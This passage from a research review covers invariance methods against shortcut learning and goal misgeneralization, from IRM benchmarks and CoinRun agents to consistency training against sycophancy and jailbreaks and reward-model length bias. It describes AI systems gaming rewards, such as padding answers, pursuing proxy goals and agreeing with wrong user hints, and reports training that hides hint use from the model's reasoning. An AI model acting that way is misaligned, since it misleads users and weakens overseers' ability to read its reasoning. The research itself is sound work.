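At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, but the effect differed by class. Accuracy fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews that named Freeman and rose by 5.1 points on positive reviews that named Sandler. The penalty had overcorrected on positive reviews, so naming Sandler now made the model more likely to label them positive. A single value of λ can therefore be too weak for one class and too strong for another, even when the environments expose the shortcut.

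### When similar environments hide the problem

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain why IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can give a low penalty to a model that relies on a spurious feature when the environments are similar. They prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Because of this limit, and because the loss cannot go below zero, the loss can't be steep where it is close to zero. A model that gets a low loss in every training environment by using a shortcut therefore also gets a low penalty, even if its predictions are imperfect.

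To remedy this, Yoshida and Slavakis imitate environments more extreme than the ones available. Suppose color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Counting the second environment twice and subtracting the first gives 2 × 80% − 90% = 70%, which corresponds to an environment where color is less reliable than in either. IRMv1's penalty cannot be combined this way, because it averages the gradient over an environment before squaring it. Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example and then average, so the penalty for a combination of environments equals the same combination of their penalties.

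The proposed method has two versions. One trains against the combination of environments with the largest penalty. The other adds the penalty's variance across environments, and was more stable in large networks. When labels are noisy, however, the new penalty is above zero even for a model that uses only the right feature, so it no longer measures invariance alone.

In a simulation with five true features and five spurious ones, making the two environments more similar raised IRMv1's error in the true features' weights from 0.49 to 1.42. The version that trains against the worst combination of environments reduced these errors to 0.22 and 1.01, so it removed a smaller share of the error when the environments were most alike. This method can only enlarge a difference that already exists between environments. If color agreed with the label 90% of the time in both, every combination would also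 give 90%.

Yoshida and Slavakis also tested four image datasets with ResNet-18, a network large enough to overfit. The last column shows the variance version of their method.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Colored FashionMNIST (clothing) | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

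On Colored MNIST, IRMv1's training penalty fell almost to zero but its test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions, which is consistent with overfitting. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the improvement to the method. IRMv1 beat ERM by 34 and 46 points on the colored datasets, where the shortcut's relation to the label changes, but made little difference on PACS and VLCS, where mainly the style or source of the pictures changes.

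### What a benchmark can detect

IRM usually gives up some accuracy on familiar data to gain accuracy on unfamiliar data. A benchmark can show that benefit only if the most accurate model on familiar data is not also the most accurate on unfamiliar data. Otherwise, giving up a useful feature just lowers the score.

DomainBed's natural datasets appear to be of this kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard methods for improving in-distribution accuracy also worked very well out of distribution. They observe that, except in Colored MNIST, a change of domain alters the pictures but probably gives little information about their labels. They question whether these are the right datasets, since someone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

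Even on Colored MNIST, the choice of environments determines whether a benchmark reveals reliance on color. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time there, the tested methods did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. When color disagreed with the label 80% of the time, this gap was much smaller, because training could now include an environment with the color correlation reversed, similar to the test environment.

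Large pretrained models also make it harder to test generalization to unseen domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for not accounting for pretrained weights, which may carry information about the supposedly unseen domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data contained similar pictures.

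A good result on one difficult test may also fail to carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on several out-of-distribution test sets after removing the part that ordinary accuracy predicted. The remaining scores were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern differed between models. A model that stops relying on negation words could therefore still rely on another shortcut.

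Two benchmarks from 2026 did not test IRM, but they confirm that methods for removing shortcuts can help when the shortcut is strong. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models on data where, for example, a patient's sex was correlated with a lung condition. The best models came from repeating rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often in training and also separating information about the two inside the network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods using little data and very strong shortcuts. So few of their validation examples contradicted the shortcut that they could not reliably choose models and settings. The best method overall was a form of targeted augmentation that created edited training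 examples to break the shortcut.

### Which explanation fits the results

Researchers have offered three explanations for IRM's mixed record: IRMv1 is a poor substitute for full IRM, the benchmarks cannot show IRM's benefits, or the training environments do not expose the shortcut. The third fits the evidence best. When Grunenwald and colleagues removed only the difference between environments, IRM's advantage disappeared. The comparison between natural genres and constructed environments in language inference also supports this explanation.

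Weak optimization explains less of IRM's poor results. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's theoretical flaws can make it worse than ERM, but it works well on Colored MNIST and many of the text tasks. Yoshida and Slavakis's improved penalty added about 3 points on Colored MNIST and almost nothing on PACS or VLCS. Optimization may matter more for large language models, since IRM removed less than half of the marker's effect when Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT.

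The training environments in the PACS benchmark don't expose a particular shortcut, and relying on one wouldn't clearly lower test accuracy, so the results can't show whether IRM would remove a harmful shortcut elsewhere. They do show that dividing data by its source is not enough to make IRM useful.

IRM can fail even when the training environments expose the shortcut. DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST has suitable environments and a suitable test, but IRM still failed there when settings were chosen using training data. A designer therefore needs both environments where the shortcut's reliability varies and a way to recognize a good value of λ. In the most successful experiments, researchers recognized one using data where the shortcut failed.

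These requirements limit how useful IRM is against goal misgeneralization. If a proxy agrees with the true goal in 70% of the levels in one batch and 90% in another of equal size, the proxy and the true goal disagree in about 20% of all levels. In CoinRun and the corner maze, ordinary training avoided most of the misgeneralization with a smaller share of such levels. Classifiers often kept the shortcut even when it failed in 15% to 20% of examples, but in Colored MNIST, the inserted-word tests and the biographies, researchers had also made 20% to 25% of the labels wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, so the true goal fits every level and the proxy fails on some. IRM would be more useful if the reward were so noisy that the proxy predicted it better than the true goal did.

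## Invariance methods and their rivals in agents that learn from reward

Langosco and colleagues suggested that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. Two groups had already built invariance objectives for agents, and others followed. These groups wanted agents that ignore irrelevant changes, so their experiments mostly contain distractors and no second goal that the agent could adopt. A narrow search that did not cover the newest work found no test of IRM on CoinRun. Researchers have directly tested which goal agents learn under two rival methods. Both methods expose the agent to levels where the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, rather than looking for an invariance.

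### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapted IRM by replacing the classifier with a policy and the loss with reward. Let R^d(π∘Φ) be the reward that policy π can expect in training environment d when it acts on a representation Φ of what the agent observes. Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO) is the problem

maximize over Φ and π: Σ_d R^d(π∘Φ)

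subject to: π ∈ argmax over π̄ of R^d(π̄∘Φ), for every training environment d

The training environments have to differ in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. To solve the problem, Sonar and colleagues borrow the game that Ahuja and colleagues devised for classifiers:

1. Each training environment gets its own policy network.
2. The agent acts on the average of the networks' scores for each action. If one network scores "left" 2 and "forward" 0, and another scores them 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the agent goes left 62% of the time.
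3. Training updates one network at a time. The update raises the averaged policy's reward in that network's own environment, while the other networks stay fixed.
4. Training cycles through the environments. It can also update Φ between cycles, but feeding the raw observations to the policy worked about as well.

The first test was a linear control problem with 20 state variables. The controller received 20 reliable readings of the state and 1,000 distractor readings, which also depended on the state, but in a different way in each training environment. Within any one environment, the distractors contained all the information required for control, so only a comparison between environments could show that they were unreliable. The table gives the average control cost in a new environment, where lower is better. A controller given the true state directly had a cost of 32.1.

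| Method | 2 training environments | 5 training environments | 10 training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Gradient descent with a two-layer linear controller | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO, raw observations | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

IPO's advantage depended on many distractors. With only 100 distractors and five training environments, the two-layer controller had a cost of 36.3, compared with 38.5 for the better version of IPO.

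In another test, a robot in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. It trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green ones. With those colours, the robot averaged a reward of 0.94 under both IPO and ordinary training, which means it finished in about 17 steps. With grey keys, which it had never seen, it averaged 0.85 ± 0.03 under IPO and 0.80 ± 0.12 under ordinary training (± standard deviation over ten runs). The gap between these averages is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance, but IPO's results were clearly more consistent from run to run.

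IPO's constraint may not explain even this difference. If 0.94 is close to the best possible reward, the ordinary policy was also nearly optimal in both training environments and therefore nearly satisfied the constraint. Any benefit would then come from how IPO trains its networks. IPO also used half the learning rate of ordinary training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

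In this experiment, key colour is a distractor, not a rival goal. The robot needs the key whatever its colour, and there is no other object it might pursue instead. If it fails to recognize grey keys and earns less reward, that is a loss of skill. To test its goal, a researcher could put a useless red ball in a room with a grey key and see which one the robot fetches.

Sonar and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to open doors whose hinges had friction of 0 or 0.1, then tested it at friction between 1.1 and 1.5. At the highest friction, robots trained with IPO opened 81.0% of doors and those given ordinary training opened 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs. Their techniques differed more than their scores. With IPO, the robot learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs. With ordinary training, it did so in one run, pushed with the outside of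 the hook in three, and mixed the two techniques in the last. Pushing with the outside of the hook works on loose hinges but is less reliable on stiff ones. The robots had learned different techniques for the same goal, so this result is also evidence about skill.

### Keeping whatever affects future reward

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that share their hidden states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes. For example, a dishwashing robot might work in kitchens with different wallpaper. The paper proves that, under assumptions about how the environments differ, an agent can ignore every variable that has no direct or indirect effect on reward. It needs the indirect causes to predict future rewards. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the immediate reward,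 but predicting later rewards also requires knowing how fast each is changing.

When the designer can list the variables and their relations are linear, the method applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each cause it finds, until no new causes appear. For images, a neural network has to learn the variables. One encoder, shared by all environments, extracts the state, and a separate encoder in each environment captures everything else. The outputs of both encoders together must predict the next observation, and the shared state must also predict the reward. A classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared state, while the shared encoder learns to remove the information the classifier uses.

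The image version predicted the movements of a simulated running robot against new background colours more accurately than a model trained on pooled data. IRM improved very slowly on this task, and Zhang and colleagues found it very sensitive to tuning. In another experiment, an agent learned to swing up a pole. Its observations included copies of the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the true state so that the agent would be more likely to rely on the copies. When the multiplier rose to 3, their agent lost much less reward than agents trained on pooled data or with IRM. As in the control problem with distractors, the shortcut interfered with the agent's control, and the agent had no alternative goal.

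The theorem also shows that invariance cannot remove one kind of wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, only opening chests earns reward, but each chest needs a key, so keys are a real cause of future reward and a correct causal representation must include them. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys it could not use, so it had overvalued a relevant feature, which discarding spurious features would not correct.

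### Learning from experts in several places

An agent can also learn from demonstrations, without seeing any reward. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) assume that an expert's actions depend on a hidden state that all environments share. Their design resembles Zhang and colleagues', with a shared encoder, separate encoders for each environment's noise, and a classifier that the shared encoder is trained to fool. It also penalizes information shared by the state and the noise, and discourages actions that lead to situations unlike those the experts visited. The method works entirely from recorded data.

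Bica and colleagues tested their method on records of intensive-care patients by having it predict whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. They added variables that matched the clinicians' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. A model could do well in training by predicting the opposite of these variables, but it would then do badly in the test. Their method predicted 85.5% of test decisions correctly, compared with 78.3% for plain imitation and 79.4% for the best existing method. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to four existing methods improved accuracy for only one, from 78.3% to 79.1%. These scores measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients did better.

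Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, come closest to the problem of goals, because their model's output is itself a reward function. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. Each demonstrator counts as a training environment. The demonstrators share one task but have different habits, and an IRMv1 penalty pushes the learned reward to reflect only what they share. In the simplest version of the model, the penalty for demonstrator e is

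‖E_e[φ] − E_model[φ]‖²

where φ lists features of a path, E_e is their average over that demonstrator's paths, and E_model is their average over the paths that the learned reward predicts. If most demonstrations take one route, a reward fitted to the pooled data can favour that route. The penalty then grows for the demonstrators who went another way.

In a grid world where three groups took different routes to the same corner, ordinary training overfitted to the demonstrated paths, while the penalized version learned a reward that took all the routes into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards from ten demonstrations by each simulated walking or running robot, and used them to train new agents in simulators with altered physics. When body mass was altered, the penalty gave the highest average score in 14 of 15 combinations of robot and learning algorithm. For a two-legged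 walker under one algorithm, it scored 4,163, compared with 3,388 for a penalty that smooths the reward and −3 for no penalty. Many of the scores varied widely, and Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot.

One of their results shows how an invariance can preserve a proxy. In a second grid world, five groups of demonstrators crossed from left to right by different routes, and the penalized method correctly recovered their common intention of moving right. But if the demonstrators had been playing CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, they would all have moved right too, and the same penalty would not have ruled out moving right as the goal.

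### What a direct test would need

The original CoinRun levels would be a poor test of IPO, because running right satisfies IPO's constraint in every batch of them. An informative experiment needs some levels where running right doesn't lead to the coin, but few enough that ordinary training still fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze offers such a range, because ordinary training there misgeneralizes until about 10% of levels are distinguishing. A researcher could move the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels in one training environment and 9% in another of equal size. Ordinary training on the pooled levels, 5% of which would be distinguishing, would probably produce a mouse that heads for the corner. If IPO produced a mouse that went to the cheese, invariance would have contributed something beyond the effect of adding distinguishing levels.

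There is reason to doubt that it would. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 of reward on average in one environment and 0.09 in the other. Each of IPO's networks learns from average reward within its own environment, so the rare levels have little influence on its updates. A method that can recognize those levels could train on them more often.

### Training on the levels where the agent falls shortest

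Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training objectives and prove a theorem about each. One objective is that of ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that a policy counts as nearly optimal in training if its average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum. Suppose also that 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that in each of them some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than 0.5 of the true reward. By the theorem, some policy is then nearly optimal in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than 0.45 of the true reward on average.

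Minimax regret training rules out this policy. An adversary selects levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best attainable reward, is high, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible value provably earns within ε of the best attainable reward on any mixture of the available levels.

A policy that observes the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse exceeds the per-level bound because it misses reachable cheese in at least one maze, however rare such mazes are.

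The guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The designer does not need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. When the agent cannot observe the whole level, the theorem gives a weaker bound, because even the best policy may have some regret.

Selecting the levels with the lowest reward would be simpler than selecting those with the highest regret, but it can fail. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so an adversary that minimizes reward could keep choosing that maze and teach the agent nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret would gain nothing by choosing it.

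Two practical methods approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay samples new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL makes small random edits to its stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in the corner maze, the dish maze and their own version of Keys and Chests. In their Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. To avoid goal misgeneralization, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in Keys and Chests and the corner maze, and about 1% in the dish maze. The regret-based methods needed a smaller share in most cases. ACCEL with exact regret values avoided goal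 misgeneralization in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, replay cannot find any. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits can create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. The edits in the main experiments could not, but a variant whose edits could create them prevented misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained none.

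### When the estimate of regret is wrong

The exact regret values came from an algorithm that solved each maze, which a designer could not do for most real tasks. The practical alternative estimates regret as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average reward there. This estimate is too low when the agent has never done well in the level.

In Keys and Chests, this error undid the advantage, and ACCEL with the practical estimate generalized worse than both ordinary training and the simpler replay method. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by luck. Suppose such a level has three chests worth one point each, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, while the true regret, ignoring discounting,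 is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary then drops the level, although training on it would have corrected the agent.

A misgeneralizing agent estimates its own regret poorly because pursuing the wrong goal keeps it from discovering how much reward was available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best attainable reward. They also expect more capable systems to be better at finding levels with high regret, so the method might improve as agents do, but their experiments were all in small grid worlds and did not test this.

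### Several candidate rewards for unlabelled levels

Minimax regret training needs a reward in the new levels. *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, addresses the case where the agent can visit new levels but receives no reward there. Its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) is a diversification method. Such methods train several models that fit the same labelled data in different ways. One such method trains a model with several outputs and penalizes the information those outputs share on unlabelled data.

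ACE started with CoinRun levels where the coin was always on the right, and learned which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right and recording the first 50 steps of each. By comparing images from these steps with the labelled images from the original levels, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

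The agent could act on this ambiguity in two ways. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidates. The other version showed a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person chose the image with the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
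|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right often hits the coin by accident, so it is an important baseline. Ordinary training beat it by 3.6 points, which better obstacle avoidance could explain. ACE with a human choice beat it by 16.2 points. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin, which is direct evidence of a changed goal. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the scores do not show how often it died on the way.

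ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it constructs the candidates, so other researchers cannot reproduce the result from the paper alone. The result also covers only one game, with two obvious candidates. A richer task might have dozens, some hard to tell apart in a picture, and one binary choice would not be enough.

Both candidates fitted every labelled level, so the labels could not show which one the designer meant. ACE turned this ambiguity into a question that a person could answer at a glance, and the person's choice supplied the information missing from the reward.

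### What each method has to be given

All these methods fail if the agent only ever has the original CoinRun levels, but for different reasons:

| Method | What the designer must provide | With only the original CoinRun levels |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant policies and rewards | Several training environments in which the proxy's link to reward or to the experts' actions varies | Running right is optimal in every environment |
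| Minimax regret training | A way to reach distinguishing levels, a correct reward in them and a good estimate of regret | Running right has no regret |
| ACE | Unlabelled levels in which the candidate goals separate, and a person to choose between them | The candidates never disagree |

Another option is for the agent to ask an expert for help when it recognizes an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this approach in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention it for cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. It requires an available expert and an agent that can tell when it needs help. A CoinRun agent that had learned to run right might not recognize a coin halfway along the level as unfamiliar.

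Minimax regret training has the strongest case for a designer with a simulator and a reliable reward. Direct tests in three mazes and a theorem about goals support it, and the designer does not need to name the proxy. ACE suits a designer who can observe the new conditions but cannot score behaviour in them. For example, a household-robot company might have video from thousands of homes but no record of which actions the owners would have approved.

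Invariance objectives are most useful when nobody can add to the existing data. With hospital records, for example, a researcher cannot change past cases to separate a shortcut from the real reason for a treatment, but several hospitals may differ enough to reveal the shortcut. For agents trained in simulation, a designer who can vary the proxy between environments can usually also create levels where it fails and train on those directly.

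A built-in symmetry could shorten the search for such levels. If the true goal and the dynamics respect the symmetry, an equivariant agent has the same regret in a level and in all its transformed copies. In the corner maze, an adversary would then need to examine only one level from each set of copies, which cuts the number of levels to search by a factor of up to eight. The symmetry would not prevent the mouse from seeking the nearest corner.

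## Invariance training in language models and reward models

In text, the counterpart of a rotation is an edit that should not change the right answer, such as rewording a question, adding the user's opinion, padding a reply with extra sentences, or changing a job applicant's name. Rotation has an exact formula, but no formula defines when two texts mean the same thing, so designers cannot build this symmetry into a layer. Instead, they train the model to treat edited copies like the original. This is a form of data augmentation, except that the label often comes from the model itself.

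### One training pair

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies invariance training to two problems. Sycophancy is the tendency to adopt a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. In one example, the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers 4 as option A and 5 as option B. The wrapped prompt adds that a math expert usually answers B.

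Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, uses such a pair in two steps. First the model answers the clean prompt, which gives a response y. Fine-tuning then makes y more probable after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

L_BCT = −log π_θ(y | x_wrapped)

Suppose y is "A", and the hint has cut the model's probability of answering A to 40%. The loss is then 0.92, and raising the probability to 90% reduces it to 0.11. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, but if the model had answered B to the clean prompt, the same loss would train it to answer B.

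Irpan and colleagues also propose activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations h instead of its words:

L_ACT = average over layers l and positions t of ‖h_{l,t}(x_wrapped) − h⁰_{l,t}(x_clean)‖²

Here h⁰ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

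### What consistency training gains and costs

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. They tested it on other question sets and with eight kinds of cue that were absent from training. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue was present. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model only on its own answers to prompts without cues.

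| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a wrongly solved example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of BCT does transfer to untrained cues, but unevenly, and the control accounts for 5 of the 16 points. The effect did not extend to rewording. When the same question was asked in ten different wordings, the model's answers varied slightly more after BCT than before (an entropy of 1.10 bits against 1.01), and the control did no better. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The model also became somewhat worse at following users when it should, with accuracy on tasks that require repeating a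 user's mistake falling from 52.4% to 45.0%.

Irpan and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment on newer models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on the same MMLU exam questions when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Avoids the suggestion: before / ACT / BCT | Accuracy: before / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 64.0% / 61.7% | 61.0% / 58.6% / 61.6% |
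| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 82.4% / 80.0% | 76.9% / 77.7% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 73.3% / 74.0% | 65.9% / 66.5% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 80.1% / 79.5% | 81.4% / 83.3% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 86.7% / 89.2% | 90.3% / 87.8% / 89.1% |

The effect on jailbreaks was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of attacks in one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The share it answered in one set of these fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this, but did not try it.

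### Has the model stopped trying to agree?

A model that should answer correctly could instead learn the proxy goal of agreeing with the user. A prompt with a wrong hint then works like a distinguishing level, because the agreeable answer and the correct one differ. BCT takes its label from the model's answer to the clean prompt, which contains no opinion to agree with. If those answers are mostly correct, BCT penalizes agreement much as moving the coin penalizes running to the right. This is the best reason to think consistency training could change a goal.

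However, a model that no longer aimed to agree should not follow a hint wherever it appears in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four consistency methods, always placing the hint before the question. All four methods worked well for hints in that position. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and a method that matches attention patterns removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow wrong hints more than it had before training. Spreading the training hints over four positions made BCT work for hints at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front.

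Gupta and colleagues also found that a few attention heads carry the influence of hints to the model's answer, and that they already do so after pretraining. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after consistency training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training weakened the hints' influence but left this pathway in place, which looks more like local suppression than a new goal.

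Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because the training loss is lowest when the model ignores the hint altogether. Gupta and colleagues tried to train the model to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones by using the true answers to correct or discard bad BCT targets. The model then kept more of its response to correct hints, but it also resisted wrong ones less.

BCT also makes it harder to tell from a model's reasoning what its answer depends on. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning much less often after BCT. This happens because BCT's target is a whole response written without any hint, so the loss penalizes mentioning one.

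Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only how often the model picks the hinted answer. It samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is the share of responses that give the hinted answer, p_ref is that share without the hint, and T is 1 if this response gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. What the reasoning mentions has no direct effect on the reward. Imran and colleagues found that rate matching reduced the effect of untrained hints at least as much as BCT did in both models they tested, and largely preserved mentions of the hint. The exception was the trained hint in one model, where mentions fell.

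### How a reward model comes to favour length

People cannot score every answer during training, so developers train a reward model to do it. They collect pairs of answers and record which one a person preferred. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the scores are 2 and 1, that chance is about 73%.

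If people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by comparing lengths, regardless of the question. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this point in *RRM* and prove that when quality and style coincide perfectly, such pairs cannot show whether people cared about quality or style, just as levels where the coin is always beside the wall cannot show which of them is the goal.

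An assistant that pads its answers to score higher with this reward model, however, is pursuing exactly what it was rewarded for. Unlike in CoinRun, the problem is a badly specified reward, so fixing the reward model addresses it. Better reward models therefore remove one source of wrong goals, but goal misgeneralization can still occur. They can help against it indirectly, because methods such as minimax regret training need a correct reward in levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to different behavior.

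Liu and colleagues add answers borrowed from other questions to the training pairs. They label an answer to the actual question as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied. An off-topic answer now loses to a relevant one even if it is long and heavily formatted. With Gemma-2-9b-it as the base, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. An assistant trained with the new reward model won 52.49% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, compared with 33.46% with the old one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the augmentation is effective. However, the original pairs remain in the data, and the longer answer is still preferred in most of them, so a reward model could learn to score by relevance first and by length when both answers are relevant.

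### Testing reward models with harmless edits

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, from paraphrases and typos to extra quotation marks, none of which should change which answer is better. In the benchmark's original mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping these layouts reduced one leading reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

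They then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original:

| Type of question | Ordinary training: original / edited | With the penalty: original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The accuracy lost to editing shrank in every row, including for kinds of edit that the training had not used. In the safety row, however, the penalized model was worse on both the original and the edited questions. The gap between the two columns shrank there only because accuracy fell more on the originals, so the gap alone would misleadingly suggest an improvement. Still, Wu and colleagues found that answers from assistants trained with the penalized model won up to 59% of comparisons against those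 from ordinary training.

A reward model should also respond when quality does change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which introduced the Crome method, therefore combines edits that change an answer's quality with neutral edits that should not affect the preference.

Other methods try to separate style from quality inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. On mathematics answers, the resulting model's average reward barely varied with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins), while ordinary reward models penalized longer answers. Since reward models don't always favor longer answers, one fixed correction for length could not remove the bias in every case.

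Even if average reward stays flat as answers get longer, the reward model may not be invariant to length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that full invariance is defined by comparing the same answer at two lengths, and such pairs are hard to produce. Training can instead make the learned representation statistically independent of length, which is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, if padding raised the scores of history answers and lowered those of chemistry answers by the same amount, average reward could be unrelated to length even though padding changed every score.

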